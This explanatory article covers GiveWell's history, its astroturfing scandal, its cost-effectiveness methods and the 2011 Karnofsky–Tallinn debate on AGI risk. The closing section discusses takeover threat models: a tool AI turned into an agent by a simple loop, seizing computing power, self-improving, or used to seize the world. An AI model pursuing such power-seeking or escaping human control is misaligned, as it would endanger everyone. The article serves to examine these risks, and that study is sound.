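# GiveWell: how it evaluates charities, and how Open Philanthropy grew out of it

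## How GiveWell began, was disciplined by its board and grew

GiveWell is an American nonprofit that searches for the charities and programs where a donation does the most good, publishes its research, and directs donors' money to those it finds. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded it in 2007, and its legal name is The Clear Fund. It works in global health and development, on programs such as mosquito nets to prevent malaria and vitamin A for young children. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell and was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. It chooses whole fields to fund, including risks from artificial intelligence.

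### A charity club at a hedge fund

In 2006 Karnofsky and Hassenfeld worked at Bridgewater Associates, an investment company in Connecticut. They formed a club with six colleagues to work out where to give. Charity Navigator, a website, rated charities' financial health with up to four stars, but this did not show whether their programs worked, so Karnofsky asked charities directly. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Quest for the Best* (2007), he recalled that they usually told him 99 percent of the money went to programs, and he answered, "I want to know if you help people." One or two charities sent him evidence, such as rising test scores, but did not rule out other causes for the rise. Private foundations refused to share what they had learned, according to GiveWell's *Our Story*.

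The two men wrote a business plan during a two-week vacation in March 2007 and then left their jobs. Karnofsky gave up $275,000 a year, and each man now drew $65,000. GiveWell puts the startup money at $300,000, all from former coworkers. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported $325,000, including $10,000 from Karnofsky himself, with most of the rest from people at the firm. The figures may differ because they count different donors.

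At first GiveWell made small grants itself. The founders scanned the tax records of about 3,500 charities, surveyed more than 1,000 and invited 246 to apply for grants totaling $140,000. They promised to post their assessments of applicants, favorable or not, along with GiveWell's own budget and the audio of its board meetings. GiveWell had planned to cover five causes in 2007 but covered only two. Its draft report on one New York charity contained errors that Karnofsky called "inexcusable." Trent Stamp, then president of Charity Navigator, said he distrusted newcomers who claimed to be smarter than everyone else in the sector.

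### The postings of December 2007

The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal both covered GiveWell on December 20, 2007. Ten days later, Karnofsky asked where he could find a good charity on Ask MetaFilter, a question-and-answer site, using the name "geremiah". According to a New York Times report reposted by the blogger Tzvee (2008) in *Times*, he answered his own question as "Holden0" about half an hour later, after three other people had replied. He recommended GiveWell without mentioning that he ran it, then returned as "geremiah" to praise GiveWell and mark that answer as the best.

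He was also arguing, as "geremiah," with one of the site's administrators. According to Createquity (2008), a blog that had followed GiveWell's rise, the administrator spotted the ruse and made it public. Other users then searched the web and found more examples. They wrote to the reporters who had just praised GiveWell, which led to several follow-up stories.

On December 31, in *I had a lapse in judgment, did a horrible thing*, Karnofsky (2007) admitted to astroturfing, which means disguising promotion as spontaneous public praise. Josh Millard, a MetaFilter moderator, commented that "you could not unintentionally play the game the way you did." Karnofsky agreed and said he had wanted people to judge the recommendation on its merits instead of dismissing it as a founder's plug.

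The apology was also incomplete. Karnofsky mentioned ten emails from "a handle that did not identify me." According to the full list GiveWell later published, he sent them to bloggers under the name of a GiveWell staff member and wrote as if he had no connection to the project. He had also posted as "geremiah" on Lifehacker and as "Research24" on the Wall Street Journal's site, though he did not remember the Research24 comment and only accepted that it was his. Both founders had commented on other sites under their own names without clearly stating who they were. Alliance magazine reported that Karnofsky had criticized other nonprofits in some of his posts.

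GiveWell's board held an emergency meeting and removed Karnofsky as executive director and board secretary, effective January 3, 2008. He stayed on as a program officer. In a public statement, the board called the deception "indefensible" (GiveWell, 2008). It offered refunds to everyone who had donated since December 1, ordered staff and directors to disclose their affiliation whenever they communicated with others, and began to meet every two weeks.

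The board disciplined Hassenfeld a week later. He told the board that he had posted a comment about GiveWell under the name "Talia" on December 31, the day Karnofsky apologized. GiveWell writes on its *Our Mistakes* page that the board made the penalties and the audio of the meeting public. *Grant Maker Disciplines Second Founder for Deception* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2008) reports that $5,000 was taken from Karnofsky's pay and that Hassenfeld was fined $5,000 but kept his post as program officer. According to GiveWell, Karnofsky's $5,000 paid for his own professional training and Hassenfeld's went toward grants. Karnofsky also lost his role as spokesman.

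Many people on MetaFilter thought the board should have fired Karnofsky. Not all the directors were independent of the founders. Bob Elliott, the chairman, was one of the original eight colleagues, and GiveWell's *Former Members of the Board of Directors* describes Greg Jensen, the treasurer, as the founders' former supervisor and a major donor. In a separate note, the two condemned Karnofsky's attempt to smooth things over by offering money, but vouched for his character. Still, the board took the top job from a founder in GiveWell's first year and let the public hear how it reached the decision. Karnofsky later came back as co-executive director. Hassenfeld now runs GiveWell.

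### What GiveWell publishes, and what it costs

Karnofsky explained the purpose of this openness in Open Philanthropy's 2016 *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*. He wanted criticism from many directions to help GiveWell improve. He also wanted to set a model for other nonprofits, which he thought had poor feedback loops, or ways to learn from results whether their work succeeds. A shop with bad goods loses customers, but the people who pay for a charity are seldom the people it serves, so a program can fail for years before any donor notices.

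GiveWell still maintains its public list of mistakes, which it last updated in November 2025. The list is meant to hold GiveWell to the standard it sets for charities and to warn donors of anything that might make them reconsider a gift. GiveWell chooses the entries and leaves out missteps that mainly cost it productivity or growth, but some entries are still embarrassing. For example, most of the program reviews that staff have done since 2016 sat in internal files because researchers put new investigations ahead of writing up old ones. GiveWell promised in 2018 to make progress on this in 2020, then posted no update until September 2023. In November 2025, it still had 22 grant pages unpublished more than three months after approval, 8 of them more than six months after. However, it had published 50 grant pages in eight months of 2025, more than in all of 2024.

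In 2009 GiveWell began regularly publishing notes from its conversations with charities and experts, so that readers could see what its sources had told it. It let the people it spoke to edit or veto the notes. GiveWell (2012) described people who learned only after a call that their words might appear online. One complained of feeling "ambushed," and staff began to raise the subject before each conversation. An audit that November found that GiveWell had posted unapproved versions of two sets of notes, and GiveWell apologized and began checking uploads weekly. By October 2023, GiveWell's *Notes from Research Conversations* described publishing notes as something GiveWell had "often" done in the past, and as less important now that GiveWell explained its grants and programs on their own pages. That seems right for GiveWell's own reasoning, but a grant page is a weaker substitute for a record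 of what outsiders said, in wording they had approved.

GiveWell published audio of its board meetings from its founding through August 2020 so that outsiders could follow how the directors governed it. It cut parts of the recordings, including nine minutes and ten seconds of the last one, under rules that protect confidential information, staff privacy and legal matters, and that also allow it to remove trivial remarks people could misread. GiveWell explained in its *Update on Board meeting transparency* (2021) that the audio did little for public understanding and took money and effort to produce. It now posts fuller papers, including directors' written questions and the staff's answers. In January 2026 it posted minutes and partly redacted attachments from the October 2025 meeting. Written answers are quicker to consult than a recording, but people draft them knowing that the public will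 read them, so they can be more polished than the discussion at the January 2008 meeting.

According to GiveWell's *Relationship Disclosures*, board member Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, takes no part in GiveWell's decisions about two grantees whose chief executives serve on a trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

All of this takes staff time, and each publication can damage a reputation as easily as build one. Coefficient Giving's *Challenges of Transparency* says that GiveWell's founders once wondered why big foundations explained so little about their giving, but came to understand why after some years of trying to explain their own.

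### Oxford and the rationalists

Carl Shulman, one of those who scolded Karnofsky under his apology, called the affair "ludicrously ironic" and advised him to discuss new ideas with someone before acting on them. Shulman and Michael Vassar belonged to a circle that Karnofsky had started to meet in 2007. Its members read and wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias and later Less Wrong, both mostly about how to reason well. Many of them supported the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worked on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly human ability across many domains, and especially of superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. At the time, people often used "AGI" for both.

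Shulman and Vassar pointed Karnofsky to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued that the best way to do good was to reduce existential risk. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential." This can include catastrophes that people survive, but Karnofsky at the time took the term to mean only extinction. He enjoyed the company but doubted the conclusions. His dispute with the Singularity Institute came later.

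A second group formed in Oxford around the philosopher Toby Ord, who started Giving What We Can in 2009. Its members pledge to give at least a tenth of their income to charities that use it well. These groups gradually merged into effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. The name came into wide use only in 2013.

GiveWell gave the movement a short list of charities to support and published its reasons for choosing them. Giving What We Can still relies on GiveWell and has ruled out evaluating charities itself in 2026. Its *Strengthening foundations & accelerating growth* (2026) reports that 10,000 people have taken its pledge and that it has recorded more than $500 million in gifts across all causes, some of which went to funds and charities that GiveWell recommends. How many people keep the pledge is uncertain, since the organization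 can see the giving of only about 30 percent of them.

Karnofsky wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2016 that the movement had also helped GiveWell, bringing it attention, donors and strong job candidates. He called it the nearest thing GiveWell had to a peer group, with critics who shared its basic goal. But when he joined a Less Wrong discussion of effective giving, introducing himself as a frequent reader, another commenter brought up the MetaFilter affair and he had to answer for it.

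### From $140,000 to half a billion

The figures below for 2018 to 2020 come from a document that GiveWell prepared for its board. The later figures and all the operating costs come from GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025*. A metrics year runs from February through January.

| Year | Funds raised | Operating costs |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $151 million | $4.6 million |
| 2019 | $179 million | $6.0 million |
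| 2020 | about $268 million | $8.7 million |
| 2024 | $415 million | $21.4 million |
| 2025 | $616 million | $23.0 million |

GiveWell's growth was less steady than it appears in the table. In late 2021 it predicted that it would raise $1 billion a year by 2025, a forecast it now calls a "massive overestimate." Because of this forecast, GiveWell told donors that it was holding money back for lack of good enough grants, and many continued to believe that it had more than it could spend. It also built up its research staff ahead of its fundraising staff.

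The $616 million total for metrics year 2025 (February 2025 to January 2026) was nonetheless a record, 49 percent above the year before. Large gifts explain most of the rise. GiveWell counted about 35,000 donors who gave a total of $496 million through it, and $360 million of that came from 39 donors who each gave $1 million or more. Another $100 million came from Coefficient Giving, for years the largest single donor to the programs GiveWell recommends.

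GiveWell directed $427 million in the same year to programs in 32 countries, and it expects the programs it funded to save about 86,000 lives. Dividing the first number by the second gives just under $5,000, but this is not the cost of saving a life. The $427 million includes grants for family planning, for research, and for raising the incomes of very poor people, while the 86,000 comes only from grants whose main purpose was to reduce deaths. The 86,000 is also a forecast, since many of the nets and vaccines have yet to reach anyone.

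The staff has grown with the money. In September 2026 GiveWell reported that its research team had grown from 38 people to 85 in two years. The metrics report gives a narrower count of 74 full-time researchers in mid-August. If each works 1,840 hours a year and spends a quarter of that time on meetings and similar tasks, together they do roughly 102,000 hours of research a year.

GiveWell projects that its 2026 grants will approach or even exceed $1 billion, more than double the 2025 total. Around $90 million of that may be due to a lower cost-effectiveness threshold for grants. The 2021 forecast is a reason for some doubt, though it was harder to make because it depended on what donors would do four years later. The 2026 projection covers grants that GiveWell itself approves, in a year already more than half over, and its policy is to start each year with enough money to cover them.

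## How GiveWell decides whether a program deserves money

GiveWell first assesses programs, such as handing out mosquito nets, and then the charities that run them. Its research process page says that the choice of program is one of the biggest influences on how much good an organization can do (GiveWell, 2026). Researchers quickly review many programs and study the promising ones in depth. GiveWell's *Process for Identifying Top Charities* (2021) lists four criteria for charities: evidence of effectiveness, cost-effectiveness, transparency, and room for more funding. The last criterion concerns what a charity would achieve with additional money, rather than what it achieves on average. GiveWell sets no fixed budget for nets or vaccines, so it compares every grant with all the others by how much good it does per dollar.

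A quick review can reject a program that deserved a longer look. Some critics think GiveWell should look for different kinds of programs altogether. 80,000 Hours' *Elie Hassenfeld on two big-picture critiques of GiveWell’s approach* discusses two proposals from critics, that GiveWell should aim directly at subjective wellbeing or at economic growth. Growth is difficult for GiveWell to target because nobody can run a randomized trial on a national economy.

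### One program worked through

Seasonal malaria chemoprevention gives young children monthly courses of antimalarial medicine while malaria is at its worst. GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024) cites a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several trials, that found the medicine cut malaria cases by 75 percent. After small adjustments, GiveWell uses 79 percent and assumes that deaths fall as much as cases do. But a large study of real campaigns found that cases fell by only about 25 to 55 percent. GiveWell trusts the trials more, but still counts the study against the program. Trials better isolate the medicine's effect, but donors pay for campaigns, in which parents give the second and third days' doses at home.

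GiveWell next models what the money buys. These are its figures for Burkina Faso as of December 2023, with the number of deaths averted calculated from the rows above it.

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Cost per child reached for a year | $5.69 |
| Children reached with $1 million | 176,000 |
| Yearly risk of dying from malaria and associated causes without the medicine | 0.67% |
| Share of those deaths that fall in the malaria season | 70% |
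| Reduction in those deaths | 79% |
| Deaths averted | about 650 |
| Cost per death averted | about $1,500 |

To compare this with programs that do other kinds of good, GiveWell needs a common unit. It counts doubling one person's consumption for a year as 1 unit of value and averting a young child's death from malaria as 116. The 116 is a moral judgment, and a donor who chose 60 instead would rank programs differently. At 116 units each, averting the 650 deaths is worth about 75,000 units for $1 million, or 0.075 units per dollar.

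GiveWell then divides the program's good per dollar by a benchmark, the good done per dollar by giving cash to people who live on $2.15 a day. The benchmark counts only what the cash lets recipients consume, not any gains in health or to the wider economy (GiveWell, 2026). It is about 0.003 units per dollar, so doubling one person's consumption for a year costs roughly $300. The malaria medicine does 23 times as much good per dollar as the benchmark, based on unrounded figures and counting only the children's deaths it prevents.

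Until November 2025, the benchmark was the cash program run by the charity GiveDirectly. GiveDirectly (2024) reported that GiveWell had more than tripled its estimate of that program's value, which GiveWell now puts at three to four times the benchmark. GiveWell kept the benchmark at its old value but stopped tying it to GiveDirectly's program, so that estimates made before and after the change remain comparable. This makes the multiples easy to misread, because a program at 6 times the benchmark is, by GiveWell's estimates, only one and a half to two times as good as a gift to GiveDirectly.

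Preventing children's deaths accounts for 80 percent of the modeled benefits in Burkina Faso. Another 4 percent comes from fewer deaths among older people and 16 percent from higher incomes later in life. The income estimate draws on two studies of historical malaria eradication campaigns, and GiveWell cuts it by 70 percent because it doubts their quality. Including the income gains and the deaths prevented among older people raises the estimate from 23 to about 29 times the benchmark. GiveWell then adds 19 percent for benefits and downsides outside the main model, subtracts 8 percent for factors particular to the charity, and subtracts 43 percent because other funders might have paid for the campaign anyway. The final figure is 18 times the benchmark.

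GiveWell's staff also give each input a range that they think has an even chance of containing the true value. Varying the medicine's effect across its range moves the final figure between 15 and 19, while varying the death rate moves it between 8 and 25. Records of causes of death are poor where malaria is common, and GiveWell adds 0.75 deaths from other causes for every death attributed to malaria, a figure it calls a "highly uncertain best guess." So the greatest doubt about this program is how many children would die without it, which no trial of the medicine was designed to measure.

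GiveWell's estimates also vary by location. Its *Short-Term SMC Campaign Gaps in Guinea, Mali, Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire, Togo* puts the cost per child at $4.52 in Cameroon and $17.15 in Côte d'Ivoire. For a grant covering parts of Uganda and Mozambique, *Malaria Consortium — SMC in Karamoja, Uganda in 2024 and Nampula, Mozambique* assumes a weaker effect, 64 percent, and estimates a cost of about $3,800 per death averted.

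The model could overstate the results everywhere because it assumes that the lives saved each year are different lives, each restored to average life expectancy. The same children receive the medicine year after year, and if those most likely to die of malaria this year are also the most likely to die of it next year, the model counts some of them twice. GiveWell's *Are our Top Charities saving the same lives each year?* describes this as a long-standing question among its researchers.

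### Room for more funding and the threshold

The 43 percent deduction in Burkina Faso accounts for room for more funding in the model. If another funder would have paid for a campaign, GiveWell's money protects no additional children there, although it frees the other funder's money for something else. GiveWell put the chance that another funder would have paid between 10 and 65 percent, depending on the location. In Chad, by contrast, it thought other funders were unlikely to pay for new districts, according to GiveWell's *Malaria Consortium — SMC Expansion in Chad* (2025). These are guesses about what would have happened without GiveWell. GiveWell could check them by seeing whether other funders filled the gaps it left open, but as of early 2024 it had not done this systematically.

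GiveWell compares the final multiple with its cost-effectiveness threshold, which it sets so that it expects to have enough money to fund every program above it. The threshold therefore depends on expected donations as much as on the programs themselves. It fell from 8 times the benchmark in November 2025 to 6 by May 2026 because GiveWell expected more money, as *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) explains. A program at 7 times the benchmark could now qualify without having become more cost-effective. The change may add around $90 million to the 2026 grants. Coefficient Giving then raised its near-term commitment to GiveWell's grants to $1 billion, mainly to bring the two organizations' thresholds closer together.

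GiveWell has to set the threshold without knowing its income, which it can predict only to within about 30 percent. Money sits idle while good programs go without if the threshold is too high, and may run out before a better program comes along if it is too low. The estimates are also too rough to reliably distinguish a program at 6 times the benchmark from one at 8 times. GiveWell says it relies heavily on other factors, such as an organization's track record, when two estimates are close, and it sometimes makes exceptions to the threshold. GiveWell's *Malaria Consortium — SMC Renewal in South Sudan* (2024) records a grant at about 7 times the benchmark when the usual threshold was 8. The campaign could use medicine already in stock, and GiveWell saw a small chance of funding larger projects there later.

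### Checking what the money did

After making a grant, GiveWell gathers monitoring data and decides whether to renew it. Most programs turn out roughly as expected, but GiveWell did not renew its support for the charity Evidence Action's chlorine dispensers at rural water points in Malawi and Uganda. The dispensers did some good, but not enough per dollar to compete with other programs. GiveWell was considering a pilot in northern Nigeria, where more people fall ill, so each dispenser might do more good (GiveWell 2026).

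GiveWell also compares the results of some completed grants with its original predictions, in reviews it calls "lookbacks." In GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), researcher Adam Salisbury says he has led five, including one on a pneumonia program. The practice is fairly recent. In 2024, GiveWell listed the lack of such checks on its malaria medicine grants as a weakness.

*Pressure-Testing Our Research as GiveWell Grows* (GiveWell, September 2026) describes the Cross-Cutting subteam, led by Alex Cohen, which does much of this work. The subteam investigates the impact of funded programs, collects better data and tries to resolve the largest uncertainties in GiveWell's research. It has also tested AI as a way to do more research and improve its quality. New researchers usually start on this team, so they learn to criticize GiveWell's models before they build their own. The subteam's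 members are GiveWell employees checking GiveWell's work, so outsiders may notice things they don't.

### Why Karnofsky would not take estimates literally

GiveWell still warns readers not to take its cost-effectiveness numbers literally. Karnofsky argued for this caution in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He criticized donors who multiply their best guesses together and give to whatever comes out highest, however unreliable the guesses. One of his examples came from Will Crouch of Giving What We Can, who had recommended a deworming charity based on a published estimate of $3.40 per year of healthy life. Crouch argued that nobody needed to investigate the 26 percent of the charity's budget that did not go to treatment programs, because the cost would rise only to $4.60 even if all of it were wasted. Karnofsky thought the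 $3.40 estimate itself needed to be checked.

His remedy was to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what one would expect before seeing the estimate. The website BeerAdvocate did something similar by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site's average of 3.66 stars. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

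For charities, Karnofsky asked Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, to work out the mathematics. Suppose the prior is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean m and variance s², and the estimate is x with error variance e². The adjusted value is

(m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

This averages the prior and the estimate, giving more weight to the more certain of the two. If m = 0 and s = 1, an estimate of 10 becomes 5 when e = 1, because the estimate is then exactly as certain as the prior. When e = 10, it becomes about 0.1.

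If the error is as large as the claim itself, as it might be for a wild guess, the formula reduces to x/(x² + 1). A claim of 1 then counts for 0.5, a claim of 10 for about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 for about 0.001. Past a certain point, larger claims count for less. A donor who thinks it cautious to assume a 99.99 percent chance that a claim is worthless would still count a claim of one million as 100, whereas under the formula it counts for about one millionth. Karnofsky offered this as an answer to Pascal's Mugging, the argument that a tiny chance of an enormous payoff should outweigh everything else.

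Karnofsky took from the formula a preference for well-grounded estimates over higher but rougher ones, and for conclusions that several unrelated lines of evidence support. He did not propose that GiveWell run the formula, because nobody knows the average value of a charity, or even which charities to average over, and he trusted his intuitions more than the mathematics. A related problem, the optimizer's curse, is that whoever picks the highest of many rough estimates will tend to pick one that is too high. Coverage Critic's *The optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) discusses Karnofsky's essay among the proposed solutions and disputes that such corrections solve the problem.

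The best reply to Karnofsky is that his result depends on the shape of the prior. A bell curve falls so quickly that a value ten standard deviations from the middle is around 10²² times less likely than an average one. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* argues that anyone who starts from this curve has all but ruled out enormous payoffs before looking at any evidence. It also warns against discounting an estimate twice, since the person who made it may already have lowered it because it seemed too good to be true.

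One could instead assume that charities differ by multiples, so that a charity is as likely to be ten times better than typical as ten times worse, and that errors in estimates are multiples too. If the prior and the estimate are equally uncertain, the median of the adjusted range is the square root of the claim. A claim to be 10,000 times better than a typical charity shrinks to 100 times better, and a claim of one million shrinks to 1,000, so the larger claim remains higher even though it is reduced by a larger factor.

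In the comments under the essay, Toby Ord agreed that donors should adjust estimates toward a prior, but said that neither a bell curve nor a log-normal distribution fitted Pascal's Mugging. Karnofsky answered that most of his arguments did not need a particular distribution. That seems right for his preference for solid evidence, but his more striking result, that ever larger promises count for ever less, does depend on the distribution. The choice of distribution hardly matters when comparing nets with vitamin A, where nobody claims a millionfold advantage, but it matters a great deal for charities that try to prevent human extinction.

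### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Karnofsky tried again without the formula in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). Sequence thinking means making a best guess at each step of one chain of reasoning, multiplying the guesses and accepting the result. Cluster thinking means looking at a decision from several independent perspectives, such as expert opinion or the record of similar projects, and limiting how much any uncertain perspective can count. Under cluster thinking, an uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times better than another therefore gets no more weight than an uncertain argument that it is 10 times better.

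His example was a choice between a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhea, and one whose research might make space colonization more likely. The sequence thinker halves the vaccine estimate twice, for weak evidence and for doubts about the organization. He cuts the space estimate by 95 percent for speculation, then by 75 percent for doubts about the organization, 80 percent for skeptical experts and 95 percent for a poor record among similar charities, which leaves one part in 8,000. He still chooses space research if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the vaccine estimate, and counting everyone who might ever live on other planets makes it far larger than that. The cluster thinker considers the same facts and chooses the vaccines, because they have a solid estimate, a better organization, expert support and a good record behind them, while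 the case for space research rests on one enormous estimate that deserves little trust.

Karnofsky's main argument for cluster thinking was that one error in a chain of reasoning can invalidate the conclusion. The economist Robin Hanson had based his case for cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, on ten propositions, each of which he thought was 50 to 80 percent likely. If one of them deserved a probability of 1 in 100,000, or if Hanson had left out an unlikely condition, his conclusion would no longer hold. Karnofsky added that good forecasting systems also combine several models and keep any one from dominating.

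Cluster thinking is less transparent than sequence thinking, which is awkward for an organization that wants outsiders to check its work. Readers can dispute a number in a chain of reasoning much more easily than the weight someone gave a general impression. Cluster thinking also favors conventional opinion, and Karnofsky admitted that he had at first resisted several ideas he later thought extremely important, including that giving does more good in poor countries. He thought the world needed more sequence thinking to generate ideas and understand problems, but he preferred cluster thinking for the final choice.

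Karnofsky also tried to derive the cap on uncertain arguments from a formal model, in GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014). According to a note added a month later, the model used medians because its distributions produced unrealistically high means. He maintained that the same points held for means. But expected value is a mean, and very large payoffs can raise a mean without moving the median, so using medians left out much of what worried his critics.

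GiveWell's current practice looks more like sequence thinking than the essay suggests. It calls its cost-effectiveness analyses the "single most important input" into its grants. When it evaluated seasonal malaria medicine, it also considered other perspectives, such as the views of malaria experts, but spent considerably less time on them than on its cost-effectiveness model.

### Disputed evidence and missing harms

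Deworming, or treating children for parasitic worms, is a hard case for anyone who prefers strong evidence. In the comments on his 2011 essay, Karnofsky rated it below nets. Everyone agreed that the pills reduced infections for a time, but he found the evidence that they improved health much weaker. A review by Cochrane, a network that summarizes medical research, had found mixed results. Karnofsky knew of only one randomized study that also tried to count the benefits to other people when treated children stop spreading worms, and it covered 75 schools in one area of Kenya. A commenter replied that no study of national programs had seriously called deworming into question. Karnofsky answered that the main studies he knew of on such programs measured only infections.

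GiveWell nevertheless went on to recommend deworming. A 2016 GiveWell post, listed as further reading in Effective Altruism Concepts' *Expected value theory*, is titled *Deworming might have huge impact, but might have close to zero impact*. Giving on those terms means accepting a real possibility of almost no benefit for the chance of a large one. This is a defensible bet, but it is in tension with Karnofsky's 2011 preference for strong evidence of a large benefit over weak evidence of a larger one. None of GiveWell's current top charities runs a deworming program.

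Another criticism concerns harm. The philosopher Leif Wenar has charged GiveWell with under-reporting the harm that aid can do. GiveWell's own review of its research gives the charge some support. In 2025 it asked AI models to find weaknesses in its work on six kinds of program, and it published the results in GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025). Several of the points that its researchers thought worth pursuing were possible harms:

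- Repeated chlorination can create by-products in drinking water that may carry cancer or pregnancy risks.
- Free chlorine dispensers might give local officials less reason to build piped water systems.
- Charities that treat malnutrition may draw health workers away from other valuable work.
- False positives in syphilis tests can lead to unnecessary treatment and stigma.

GiveWell had already identified the first three but had not resolved them, and its model for malnutrition treatment made no deduction for lost health workers. It replied that such programs might also offset the loss by bringing more people into contact with health services, and that it planned to study both effects. It did not expect the chlorination concerns to change its assessment much, but said that even a two-year delay in getting piped water could do substantial harm.

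About 85 percent of the AI criticisms were misunderstandings or seemed unlikely to affect GiveWell's conclusions, and some cited evidence that did not exist, including focus groups in Kenya and Malawi. By December 2025, GiveWell's informal impression was that the useful share had doubled to around 30 percent. Each review took about 75 minutes of staff time. The models helped most with programs GiveWell had studied least. They rarely found anything new about nets, though the reviews included the possibility that better housing might explain some of the fall in malaria that GiveWell credits to nets.

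## Judging an organization without a track record: the Singularity Institute, 2011–2012

GiveWell can check a malaria program against trials and death records, but the Singularity Institute had no comparable evidence because it was trying to prevent a disaster that had never happened. Its staff thought that someone might build an AGI far more intelligent than humans within 20 to 100 years, and that it would reshape the world to suit its own goals. They wanted to make sure that it was a "Friendly AI," one whose goals are in reasonable harmony with what humans want. They argued that builders who didn't take great care would leave most of what people value out of the AGI's goals, and humanity would not survive. People kept asking GiveWell about the institute, so Karnofsky had to find another way to judge it.

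### The February 2011 interview

Karnofsky met Jasen Murray, who ran the institute's visiting fellows program, in February 2011. The institute was spending about $500,000 a year and had raised somewhat more, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. It had no immediate plans for more money, though a team to build a Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year. Since the institute was not yet seeking new donors through GiveWell, Karnofsky asked what he should tell its existing ones. He used stock market terms, with "hold" meaning they should keep giving and "sell" meaning they should stop.

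Karnofsky already accepted that an AGI with the wrong goals could end humanity, but he doubted that this team could do anything about it. He knew too little about AI to trust his own doubts, so he looked for achievements that an outsider could recognize, such as patents, publications and commercial products. According to his notes, he suggested that a group with rare insight into AGI should be able to produce something harmless and useful along the way, such as translation software, which would bring in money and prestige and give the institute a feedback loop. The institute's side answered that publishing knowledge about how to build AGI could bring the disaster closer, which was a coherent reason for secrecy but left donors with even less evidence to judge it by.

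Some supporters had told Karnofsky that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. He rejected this argument as Pascal's Mugging, and the institute's side agreed with him: "Others may invoke Pascal's Mugging on our behalf but we don't."

Louie Helm, who became the institute's director of development that September, later complained that it was "a complete lie" to call this an interview with the institute. Helm wrote that Murray ran a student program and knew nothing about the institute's funding needs. Karnofsky replied that he had asked Michael Vassar, one of the institute's leaders, whom to meet, and Vassar had sent him to Murray. Vassar and Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, had both corrected the notes before Karnofsky published them. Helm admitted that he had not known this. Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director in November 2011, also thought that Murray's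 answers had represented the institute badly. The interview is therefore better evidence of how poorly the institute explained itself than of what it planned.

Readers of *GiveWell.org interviews SIAI* (2011) argued over the same gap. One supporter said the institute could not expand the way a health program can, because it depended on finding the right people. Another replied that the institute should then be able to describe people it would hire if it had the money.

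### The Google Maps AGI

Murray's side had named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as one of the institute's most impressive supporters. Tallinn had spent several days around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal of the institute's ideas, found none and became a donor. Karnofsky thought talking to Tallinn might change his view, so he called him on May 10, 2011, and they argued by email until June 24. In the record they published (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Tallinn puts the chance that people will die in an AGI disaster in double digits and compares the institute's work to defusing a bomb.

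Dario Amodei, who joined the call, wondered whether the "whole 'defusing a bomb' framework" was wrong. He found the ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI so vague that they might not apply to what actually happened, and warned that trying to defuse the bomb might set it off. Karnofsky thought there might well be a bomb, but that nobody yet understood bombs well enough to help a later bomb squad. Tallinn replied that human intelligence had already transformed the planet, so anyone who thought the institute's work useless had to prove it.

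By email, Karnofsky described an AGI that would work like Google Maps. He wrote it out as a short program, which in plain words goes like this:

```
goal = what the user wants
for each possible action:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score the outcome against the goal
report the action with the best score
```

Only the prediction step would have to do something that people and computers could not already do. Karnofsky pictured it as the human brain's method of prediction, running on faster hardware with more data. The program would then report its results without acting on them, much as Google Maps suggests a route but leaves the driving to the user, who can ask for a different one.

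Tallinn answered that a programmer could turn this into an agent with a trivial loop that asked for the best action, carried it out and asked again. He gave the example of a loop that kept asking what data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that such a loop would probably work. He worried more about a greedy person using the system to take over the world, and thought such a person would ignore any Friendliness research.

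Tallinn also expected the builders to ask the system for improvements to its own code, especially if they had rivals. Karnofsky thought they would ask for medicines or weapons first. He also doubted the system could easily improve on a method that evolution had refined over millions of years. Tallinn pointed out that evolution had selected for the survival of genes, not for clear thinking, and had worked with poor materials.

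Tallinn thought most of the danger lay in the prediction step itself, because a powerful system might seize more computing power or run its own experiments to answer a very hard question. He wrote that Karnofsky, by calling all of this "predict," had made the function "a rug" that hid every problem. Karnofsky replied that people routinely predict the results of an action without performing it, and that computers already work through complex formulas without interfering in the world.

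On June 24 Tallinn tried to sum up Karnofsky's position as a claim that, barring other catastrophes, it was at least 99 percent likely that the first AGI would be a Google Maps AGI, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. Tallinn put the chance of all three below 10 percent based on the number of conditions alone, and probably below 1 percent after considering the other evidence. Three independent conditions that are each 80 percent likely have only a 51 percent chance of all holding (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). For a joint chance of 99 percent, each would need to be about 99.7 percent likely. Tallinn's conditions are probably not independent, since people careful enough to build a tool would also be careful about how they used it. This raises the joint chance, but 99 percent still looks far too confident.

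Karnofsky called Tallinn's summary close enough for the moment, though not exactly his position. He thought narrower AI would most likely make the institute's work obsolete before anyone built an AGI. A "philosopher AI," for example, might quickly outdo everything the institute had written. The Google Maps AGI was his answer in case AGI came first. He also thought the whole discussion might look silly in 50 years. Any one of these possibilities would have made the institute's work irrelevant, but Tallinn's summary covered only the Google Maps case, which needed three things to go right.

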